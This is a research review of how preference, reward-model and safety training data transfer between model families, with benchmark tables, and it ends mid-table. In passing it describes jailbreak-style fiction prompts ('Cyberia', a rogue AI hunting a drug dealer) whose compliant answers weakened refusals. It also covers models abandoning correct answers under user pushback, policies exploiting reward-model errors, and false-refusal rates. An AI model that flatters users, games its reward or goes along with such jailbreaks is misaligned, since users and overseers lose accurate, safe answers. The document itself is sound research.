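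The most important missing comparison for this subject is with preference pairs written only by the model in training. Tülu 3's most on-policy mix still used another model's response in every pair, and Olmo 3's developers did not include such pairs among the sources they compared. Both teams released their SFT checkpoints and prompts, so anyone could generate the missing pairs, have the same judge label them and run DPO with the same settings. That experiment would test only the preference stage, because both checkpoints had already been trained on other models' writing during SFT.

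Standard benchmarks can also miss what a borrowed dataset does to a model. Blank and colleagues trained Tülu 3's Llama-based SFT checkpoint on Olmo 3's Instruct preference data. The model became more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Tülu 3's own preference data had slightly reduced that tendency in the same checkpoint.

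## Reward models: the same preference data on different pretrained models

When developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, the policy learns only from its own responses, but pretraining can still matter in two ways. A reward model starts as a language model, which may affect what it learns from the pairs. A developer may also download a reward model and use it to train a policy that was pretrained differently.

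### What Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models favor

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a chat model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and training the result on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the original model remains after this process. They compared ten high-ranking public reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Six started from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2 models.

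Their method gives a reward model a prompt, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with a single token as the complete answer, and records the score. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary ranks all possible one-token answers without sampling. In 2025, Christian and colleagues had noticed that a Gemma-based reward model ranked variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked variants of "Freedom" highest.

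To test this more broadly, they wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring a whole vocabulary for every prompt would have taken too much computation, so for the ten public models they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled. One sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship").

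When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher, with differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher-ranking family would be above one from the other family about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a lot. Both families had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

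The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something like values, since a reward model that simply gave certain words high scores would rank them highly for both kinds of prompt. Results were less consistent for the second dictionary, which covers moral concepts. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the order of the model families was the same whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst thing, so these scores seem more likely to reflect the words themselves.

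### Where the difference comes from

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words, both in the chat versions and in the versions with pretraining only. They also compared the chat models over the whole vocabulary that the two families share. DPO's derivation expresses a reward as a log-ratio between two policies, so one can treat the difference between any two language models as a reward. Raw log-ratios are dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted each one by the token's average probability:

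$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. If Gemma writes "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the score is −0.44. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion scores almost zero, although its log-ratio is much larger in magnitude than that of "Love". On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

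They then trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then persisted. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. More pairs brought the two reward models closer together, but it took about 100,000 to remove most of the difference. The choice of dataset had little effect.

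The gap from the Llama-based reward model was more persistent with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reward model built on Qwen had an even stronger bias toward communion than Gemma's, and the gap did not narrow at all during training on the Skywork pairs. It also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also show a large Llama–Gemma gap. However, their developers added a term to the loss to preserve the original model's ability to write text, so these models are a poor guide to ordinary training.

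The training runs alone do not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because they started from chat models that Meta, Google and Alibaba had post-trained in different ways. The evidence for an effect of pretraining comes from the matching pattern in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. The runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This may preserve more of the starting model than training all the weights would.

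One-word answers are a narrow test. Preference datasets consist mostly of longer responses, and few pairs are relevant to whether love is greater than freedom. A reward model therefore has to extrapolate, and its scores unsurprisingly reflect the starting model's leanings where relevant data is scarce. An earlier search for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens found similar patterns, though Christian and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They did not use the reward models to train policies, so it is unknown how much a policy would pick up the leaning.

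### How much the base changes accuracy

A reward model can score text about freedom oddly and still rate ordinary answers accurately. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on HelpSteer2's preference data and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model. In each size group, the best alternative scored 3% to 14% higher than Llama 3, the usual choice of base at the time. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently better than Llama 3 models of similar size.

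Post-training also affects the score, so the differences between families can't all be attributed to pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model scored 72.9 on RewardBench when trained from the pretrained model, 83.2 from Meta's Instruct version, and 84.2 from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. With pretraining held fixed, post-training changed the score by up to 15.5%, slightly more than the largest difference between families.

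Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark is harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one good response among four, so guessing gives 25% on those prompts. They trained reward models from Llama and Qwen models with and without post-training, always using the same combination of preference data from Tülu 3 and Skywork. The table gives accuracy in percent.

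| Starting model | Average | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |

Qwen's seven-point advantage in math was present before any post-training, but it is only suggestive because the benchmark has just 183 math problems. On safety, by contrast, the pretrained Llama and Qwen models learned to judge almost equally well from the same pairs. The ten-point safety gap appeared only with the Instruct versions, which suggests that it came from Meta's and Alibaba's post-training. The scores come from the best run in each sweep over training settings, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

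Each dataset's strengths carried over from one base model to another. Malik and colleagues took five post-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Tülu, and trained them on each dataset separately. For all five, Skywork's data gave better safety judgments than Tülu 3's, by 5 to 9 points, while Tülu 3's data gave better factuality judgments, by 8 to 13 points. Results on one base can therefore help a developer choose between two datasets for a reward model built on another, even though the absolute scores will differ.

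### A reward model from one lineage and a policy from another

A reward model that is accurate on a benchmark may still train a policy poorly. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the checkpoint averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. DPO on Tülu 3's preference data had raised the same checkpoint's average to 60.3.

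They also tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The Tülu checkpoint wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. The last column of the table gives the average score of the picked responses on seven benchmarks, so it is not on the same scale as the PPO column.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
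|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT or final version | Tülu 3's, with or without Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3's, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork's only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3's, with or without Skywork's | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

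PPO with any of the nine matched reward models worked about as well as DPO, even though their RewardBench 2 scores spanned almost 19 points. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 responses, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Training with the most accurate of the three raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, to 54.5.

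One comparison used three reward models trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and changed only the starting model. The policy scored 56.4 with the reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, and 59.5 and 60.3 with the two built on Tülu 3 SFT.  Starting from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tülu 3 SFT therefore eliminated more than half of the policy's gain.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for this kind of training should come from the same lineage as the policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 have the same base model, so neither pretraining nor the tokenizer can explain the drop, and the result is not evidence that pretraining has to match. The experiment includes no reward model from another family, because the researchers left out reward models with other tokenizers, which are complicated to combine with PPO.

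The cause must lie in post-training or in how the two models interact. Reward models built on Tülu 3's final version, after DPO and reinforcement learning, worked well for the SFT checkpoint (59.8 and 59.9), so more post-training is not harmful in itself. The Llama-based reward models also had examples of the policy's writing, since Tülu 3's preference data includes responses from the SFT checkpoint. The scale of the scores could also explain the gap. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, the same KL penalty restrains the policy half as much. Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty and saw the same gap, but a stronger penalty might have been a more useful test.

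The most helpful experiment would be the reverse one, with Llama 3.1 Instruct as the policy. If Llama-based reward models trained it better than Tülu-based ones, the match between policy and reward model would clearly matter. If the Tülu-based ones still gave better results, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct may just work poorly for PPO.

The reward models in the Skywork-only rows had a different mismatch. They started from the right checkpoint but were not trained on the kind of prompts used in PPO, and the policy improved less. Adding Tülu 3's data brought the result back to 60.4.

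Errors in a reward model matter less in best-of-N sampling than in PPO. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only ranks what the policy already writes, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87. Errors also matter less when a reward model selects pairs for DPO. In the InCo-DPO experiments, training on pairs selected by ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, raised Gemma's win rate.

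Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers would train a new reward model from their own checkpoint on the same public preference pairs. This advice implies that preference data is easier to reuse across pretrained models than a reward model trained on it.

### Reward variance

An accurate reward model can fail to teach a particular policy for a fairly simple reason, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out mathematically. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Learning also depends on how far apart it scores the responses that the policy actually writes. They measure this with the reward variance:

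$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

This is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. It depends on the policy $\pi$ as well as on the reward model $r$.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and each of two policies writes two of them about half the time each and almost never writes the other two.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model's score | Written by |
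|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.00 | Policy 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.05 | Policy 2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.05 | Policy 2 |
| D | −0.6 | −1.00 | Policy 1 |

The reward model ranks all four answers correctly, so its accuracy is perfect. Both policies have an average quality of zero, and both have a good answer to learn. But the reward variance is 400 times lower for Policy 2 (0.0025) than for Policy 1 (1). Reinforcement learning strengthens the better answer in proportion to the gap between the two scores, so the initial update is 20 times weaker for Policy 2. Something like this could happen if a reward model had learned to tell good answers from bad ones mainly in one model's writing style.

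Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, that lower limit is about 7 times higher for Policy 2. Low variance slows training because it makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly. They also proved that there are pairs of reward models that work well for opposite groups of policies. Each reward model gives a high score to a single good answer, which one group writes fairly often and the other almost never. The first group therefore improves quickly under that reward model and the other arbitrarily slowly, although all the policies start out equally good. This second proof treats every response as a separate entry in a table, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in real language models.

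Some training methods reduce the problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would give both policies in the example equally strong updates. But it would also magnify any errors in Policy 2's closely spaced scores. Razin and colleagues report that the practical lessons of their theory also hold for GRPO.

They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B as the policy and trained five reward models from it. The preference pairs came from the policy itself for some prompts and were borrowed from UltraFeedback for the rest. ArmoRM labeled all the pairs and served as the true reward.

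| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses was the most accurate on those responses but the least accurate on the policy's, which it also separated least. Using the policy's own responses for half of the prompts fixed most of this and reduced accuracy on UltraFeedback only slightly. Mixing both sources also helped in Li and Khashabi's DPO experiments. However, Pythia-2.8B is much weaker than most of the models in UltraFeedback's pool, so the mismatch includes a large difference in quality as well as in pretraining.

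After one epoch of reinforcement learning, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The negative sign deserves little weight because the calculation used only six reward models, one of which was an artificial version of ArmoRM that ranked everything correctly but had its scores shrunk a thousandfold on half the prompts. Both variance and accuracy seem to matter, since for a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, variance alone had a correlation of only 0.41 with true improvement, while an average of the two reached 0.89.

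In the first epochs, training with some of the imperfect reward models raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than training with ArmoRM itself. With longer training this advantage faded, and the true reward could fall as the policy learned to exploit the reward models' errors.

Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. This shows that a different tokenizer is not a fundamental obstacle, since a reward model can read the policy's response as text. The reward model that produced the largest true improvement differed between policies and was not always the most accurate one. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy, and its own scores rose the most during training, but it did not produce the best responses. ArmoRM was again the standard for measuring true improvement,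 and since it is built on Llama 3, it may not be neutral between model families.

Low reward variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models improved the Tülu policy so little. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so if the policy had improved quickly and then collapsed, the reported score should have been higher than 54.5. Slow learning from the start fits this result better. But they do not report the variance of their reward models' scores, and a reward model that pushed the policy in an unhelpful direction would produce the same result.

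### Leaning toward the base model's own outputs

A reward model may also favor text that resembles what its starting model would write. To test this, Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and ranked them with reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Some of the eight models are better than others, so the researchers compared the reward models with each other, checking whether those built on Tülu ranked Tülu's responses higher than the others did, and likewise for Llama and Qwen.

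All three groups of reward models slightly favored responses from their own base model. This held both for reward models trained on Tülu 3's data and for those trained on Skywork's, so the preference data did not create the bias, though reward models trained on Tülu 3's data favored Tülu's responses more. Tülu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share their pretraining, but the reward models built on them still favored different responses, so at least part of the effect must come from post-training.

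This lean is a reason for caution about matched reward models, which otherwise did well. A reward model may reward a policy from its own lineage for habits the policy already had. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) checked for a similar problem with a language model as the judge. It used a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model to act as a caregiver, then had DeepSeek-V3.2 score the result again in case the training had rewarded Qwen's phrasing instead of good care.

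### A Qwen2.5 reward model for Qwen3 policies

Mismatched reward models can work well in practice. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia post-trained Qwen3's 8B and 14B base models. After SFT, Nvidia ran reinforcement learning with a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is from an earlier generation and had quite different post-training. The reward model was trained on 82,000 pairs, mostly from the HelpSteer datasets.

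| Policy | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning only | 71.7 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| 8B, with and without reasoning | 70.0 | 90.1 | 70.8 | 50.1 |
| 14B, reasoning only | 76.9 | 93.1 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by 16 to 20 points. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose too, although the training prompts included neither subject. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell by 12 to 21 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the reward model giving high scores for qualities that people like, which can conflict with strict constraints such as a word limit. A matched reward model trained on the same pairs might well have caused a similar drop. A later round of training with automatic checks more than made up the loss.

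They had tried a closer match, Qwen3-14B, and rejected it. Trained on the same preference data, it scored 91.7 on RewardBench, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 93.2. The input format had a much larger effect than the model generation. When they formatted the input for Qwen3's reasoning mode, its score fell to 46.4, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The reward model's size may explain why this mismatch did so little harm. It had five to nine times as many parameters as the policies, whereas the reward models that failed with Tülu were the same size as the policy. In separate tests with a 7B policy, Wang and colleagues found that training with a 7B reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while training with the 72B one kept their length stable and led to better results. They also drew the training prompts from the reward model's own dataset, because unfamiliar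 prompts often made training unstable or made it collapse. That agrees with the weaker results of the Skywork-only reward models.

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have the same developer, and their pretraining data may overlap considerably. Ahrabian and colleagues estimated how familiar various models were with a million public documents and found that the estimates for Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 were more alike than those for models from different developers. Nvidia's result therefore shows that a reward model can work across model generations and very different post-training, but it is a weaker test of transfer between unrelated families.

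## Safety data: refusals and safe answers written by another model

Malik and colleagues trained pretrained Llama and Qwen models as reward models on the same pairs, and both learned to judge safety about equally well. A policy has a harder task because it must write the refusals itself and also answer normally the many requests that only look dangerous.

### What a safety dataset contains

A safety dataset contains harmful prompts, some stated plainly and some written as jailbreaks. Many datasets also include harmless prompts, some of which share words or topics with the harmful ones. The responses are refusals, safe answers that give no dangerous help, or ordinary answers to the harmless prompts. Labels record whether a prompt or response is harmful, or which of two responses is safer.

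The prompts depend least on any particular model, although a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. The labels depend on the judge and on a policy about what to refuse. The responses depend most on the model that wrote them, since they carry its stock phrases, style of reasoning and threshold for refusing.

Developers of many model families have reused four open datasets in particular. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the last two.

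| Dataset | Contents | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with two replies, which people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness | Anthropic's early models |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Response pairs with separate labels for the more helpful and the safer response | Alpaca models, built on Llama |
| WildGuard's training data | Prompts and responses labelled for harm and refusal, used to train a safety classifier | Various language models |
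| WildJailbreak | Harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and jailbreak-style, with responses | OpenAI models |

Researchers often reuse only part of a dataset. Some keep HH-RLHF's harmful prompts and have a newer model write the refusals, and many use WildJailbreak's prompts for testing.

### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of violent requests, all paired with another model's refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The receiving model normally refuses in other words and gives this opening a probability of 5%. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on a target token's score equals one minus its current probability, so the borrowed opening gets a push of 0.95, compared with 0.1 for an opening the model already uses 90% of the time. The borrowed opening therefore changes the model more, and some of the change can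 reach other prompts that contain "kill", such as "How do I kill a Python process?", from a programmer who wants to stop a frozen program.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) provides evidence for this spread. It fine-tuned models on toxic prompts from HH-RLHF paired with refusals written by GPT-4o, and false refusals appeared early in training. It also measured how strongly an update on one prompt changes the model's output on another. Between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, this influence stayed high throughout training. A model's own refusals can spread in the same way, and the experiment didn't include them for comparison, so it can't show that GPT-4o's wording made the problem worse.

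Adding harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones counteracts the spread of refusals to harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes generating 248 such examples from phrases that had come to trigger refusals. On Llama and Qwen models, these examples gave a better balance between safety and avoiding false refusals than about 22,000 generic instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

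### The same safety data on different families

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) compared their method with several others that use the whole of PKU-SafeRLHF, including DPO on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences. The table shows harmful compliance, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, averaged over seven benchmarks. Ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics and programming.

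| Model | Harmful compliance before | After DPO | Ability before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9 | 1.7 | 71.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6 | 8.9 | 68.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3 | 4.4 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 15.8 | 63.6 | 61.2 |

One Qwen model and one Llama model became safer and the other two became less safe, so model family does not predict the result. The two that became less safe are larger and belong to older generations, and either difference might matter. The training method mattered at least as much, since BFPO, another preference method, lowered harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B to 2.5% with the same dataset.

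The fall in ability comes mostly from AlpacaEval, where Qwen2.5-7B's win rate dropped from 96.0% to 59.1%. GSM8K scores rose in all four models. The fall may be partly because the models picked up the style of the weaker Alpaca models, whose answers make up the dataset.

W-DOOR, a method with two training objectives, lowered GSM8K scores much more for the Llama models than for the Qwen models. The two Llama models fell from 72.8 to 3.6 and from 66.3 to 1.4, while the two Qwen models fell from 73.1 to 42.3 and from 70.4 to 63.8. The difference could come from pretraining, but it could also come from the developers' own safety training, which all four models had been through.

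That earlier training makes chat models hard to compare. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Because developers don't disclose their safety data, the paper's main analysis starts from base models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 open models and found that refusal habits were stable within families across sizes and generations. It attributes this to post-training, but models in a family often share much of their pretraining data too, so pretraining could also explain the pattern.

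### Exchanging safety data between two models

In the *ThinkSafe* (2026) method, a model receives each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, and a safety classifier discards the responses that don't refuse. The model then trains on the remaining responses, without the instruction. In one experiment, the researchers generated data this way with Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and trained each model on the other's data.

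The DeepSeek model's average harmful compliance fell by 14.3 points when it was trained on Qwen's data. Both models reasoned worse after training on the other's data, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning. Because the method stayed the same, this comparison isolates the source of the responses well, but it doesn't isolate pretraining, since DeepSeek made its model by further training an earlier Qwen model. Qwen3's loss may come from differences in post-training, or from imitating a model that reasons less well.

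*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding more unmodified safety data moved a model further from its original distribution and lowered its reasoning scores. Both effects shrank when the researchers reworded a larger share of the data to suit the model while keeping the safety content. This supports the idea that distribution mismatch, whatever its origin, is a cause of lost ability.

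*More is Less* (2025) compares sources of responses for the preference pairs used in DPO safety training. Models complied with harmful requests least often when trained on their own responses, ranked by a reward model. They complied more often when the responses came from a pool of up to 11 models, and most often when the chosen response always came from a stronger model. This last method encourages the kind of style shortcut that Curci and colleagues found. Razin and colleagues had found that training on a model's own pairs could lower its refusal rate, but most of their pairs compared one refusal with another.

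### Replacing only the harmless answers

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Qwen3-8B wrote its own refusals in every run. To limit false refusals, they added about 5,000 harmless examples from SafeChain, a dataset with answers from a stronger outside model. They then replaced those answers with Qwen3-8B's own, keeping nearly all the prompts.

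When trained on SafeChain's answers, the model refused 15.2% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. When trained on its own answers, it refused 5.2%, or 25 fewer prompts. In a second version of the experiment, which filled gaps in the refusal data with generic refusals, using the model's own answers lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%. Harmful compliance rose modestly as refusals fell. The evaluation covers refusals and unsafe answers but not general ability.

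This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the source. The training method stayed the same, but a classifier checked Qwen's answers and nobody had checked SafeChain's. The source still seems the likelier cause, because training on the harmless examples kept the model's token probabilities along each stored answer close to those of a frozen copy, rather than teaching the model to imitate the answer. An occasional bad answer should therefore have done little damage. Training this way on the model's own text protects the reasoning that normally leads it to answer, while using SafeChain's text protects its behavior along reasoning it would rarely write.

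*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports a similar problem in LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images. Three sets of safety data from external teachers made it much safer but also made it refuse harmless requests more often.

Training a model on its own refusals does not by itself prevent false refusals. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a fuller set of its own refusals without harmless examples, harmful compliance on general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2.0% to 74.0%. In a separate run, adding harmless prompts written as close counterparts to harmful ones lowered false refusals on similar unseen prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals of the harmful counterparts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

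### Self-distillation for reasoning models

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares more training methods on models that reason before they answer. STAR-1 is ordinary SFT on safe responses from external models, while ThinkSafe and EOPSA use text generated by the model being trained. The table gives average percentages for four safety tests, two tests of false refusals, and four tests of reasoning and programming.

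| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | False refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 45.6 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| | STAR-1 | 11.7 | 22.8 | 57.3 |
| | ThinkSafe | 20.5 | 2.6 | 60.3 |
| | EOPSA | 8.9 | 6.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 28.6 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 72.6 |
| | ThinkSafe | 7.0 | 2.8 | 74.1 |
| | EOPSA | 1.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 54.8 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
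| | STAR-1 | 8.0 | 29.2 | 66.3 |
| | ThinkSafe | 29.6 | 4.2 | 64.8 |
| | EOPSA | 3.9 | 14.6 | 66.7 |

STAR-1's external data led to five to nine times as many false refusals as ThinkSafe's self-written data. It also harmed reasoning more in the two Qwen3 models, but not in the DeepSeek model. STAR-1 and ThinkSafe also differ in their prompts and in how much harmless data they include, so the gap can't be attributed to the source of the responses alone.

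EOPSA changes the training method as well. The model being trained, the student, starts to answer a harmful prompt, and a second copy of it, instructed to refuse, acts as the teacher. Liu and colleagues found that much of the difference between the two copies was irrelevant to safety, such as changes in punctuation. They therefore train the student to match the teacher's probabilities only at tokens where the teacher moves toward caution, for example by writing "But" or "illegal" where the student would have continued its answer. A language model compiles a separate list of these words for each model family, because families express caution in different words.

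They also cut the student's answers short. If the student has written too much of a harmful answer, the teacher can no longer steer the answer back toward a refusal, and its corrections become unreliable. The cutoff moves later as the student becomes safer.

Plain self-distillation also uses the student's own text but trains on every token. On Qwen3-1.7B, it did worse than EOPSA on both harmful compliance (16.5%) and reasoning (60.5). On the DeepSeek model, harmful compliance was 24.4% with plain self-distillation and 3.9% with EOPSA, but false refusals were higher with EOPSA, at 14.6% compared with 5.4%. So even when a model learns from its own text, the training method can greatly change its rates of harmful compliance and false refusal.

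### A self-made teacher without written refusals

In SafeSteer, the teacher is an altered copy of the model being trained. Li and colleagues record how the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless instructions, then add that difference to every token's activity, which makes the copy refuse almost everything. The original model then writes responses to 100 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for only 50 tokens associated with refusal.

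Harmful compliance fell from 2.9% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B and from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama models improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. Average ability changed by less than a point in all four models, compared with losses of 2.0 to 7.5 points after DPO on the full dataset. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the responses' source, because the training method and the number of examples also changed. The teacher also refuses harmless requests, so it would be useful to know the rate of false refusals, but none of the seven safety benchmarks measures it.

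Self-generated text also caused the worst failure in the study. When Li and colleagues picked the 50 tokens from responses that Llama-3-8B wrote without the added refusal signal, most were line breaks and other formatting. After training, harmful compliance on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%.

### How Olmo's preference data weakened refusals

Olmo 3's Instruct preference data, called Dolci, shows that borrowed data can do harm without any obvious mismatch. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, wanted to predict from Dolci's preference pairs alone what DPO would teach.

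They first fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on Olmo 3's SFT data. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They grouped similar pairs and checked which features were more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. After DPO, the model's behavior had changed largely as predicted ($R^2 = 0.9$).

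One warning sign was a group of pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of the prompts used fiction as an excuse. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt set in "Cyberia", a world without ethics, where the model is to play a rogue AI and find a drug dealer, and the chosen response plays along. DPO on such pairs changed the model's behavior. Before DPO, it refused to describe an illegal gun modification for a thriller, but afterwards it tried to help.

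Bhalla and colleagues tested three repairs: removing pairs, changing the DPO loss, and steering the model's internal activity during training. Steering reduced harmful compliance less than changing the loss did in every model. For each model they found the direction in its internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then used it to score how strongly each response expresses refusal. The first repair removes the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response expresses refusal most strongly relative to the chosen one. The second, called reward shaping, keeps every pair and changes the DPO loss to

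$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\lambda(s_w-s_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the usual difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are their refusal scores. If $\lambda=-2$ and the chosen response scores 2 lower than the rejected one, the added term is 4. The loss is then already small when training starts, and the pair's first update is about 28 times weaker than in ordinary DPO. If the chosen response scores 2 higher instead, the first update is almost twice as strong as in ordinary DPO. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals more than training on the original labels alone would.

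The table shows average harmful compliance in percent. The first three models used Dolci, and Tülu 3 70B used its own preference data.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | 5% of pairs removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
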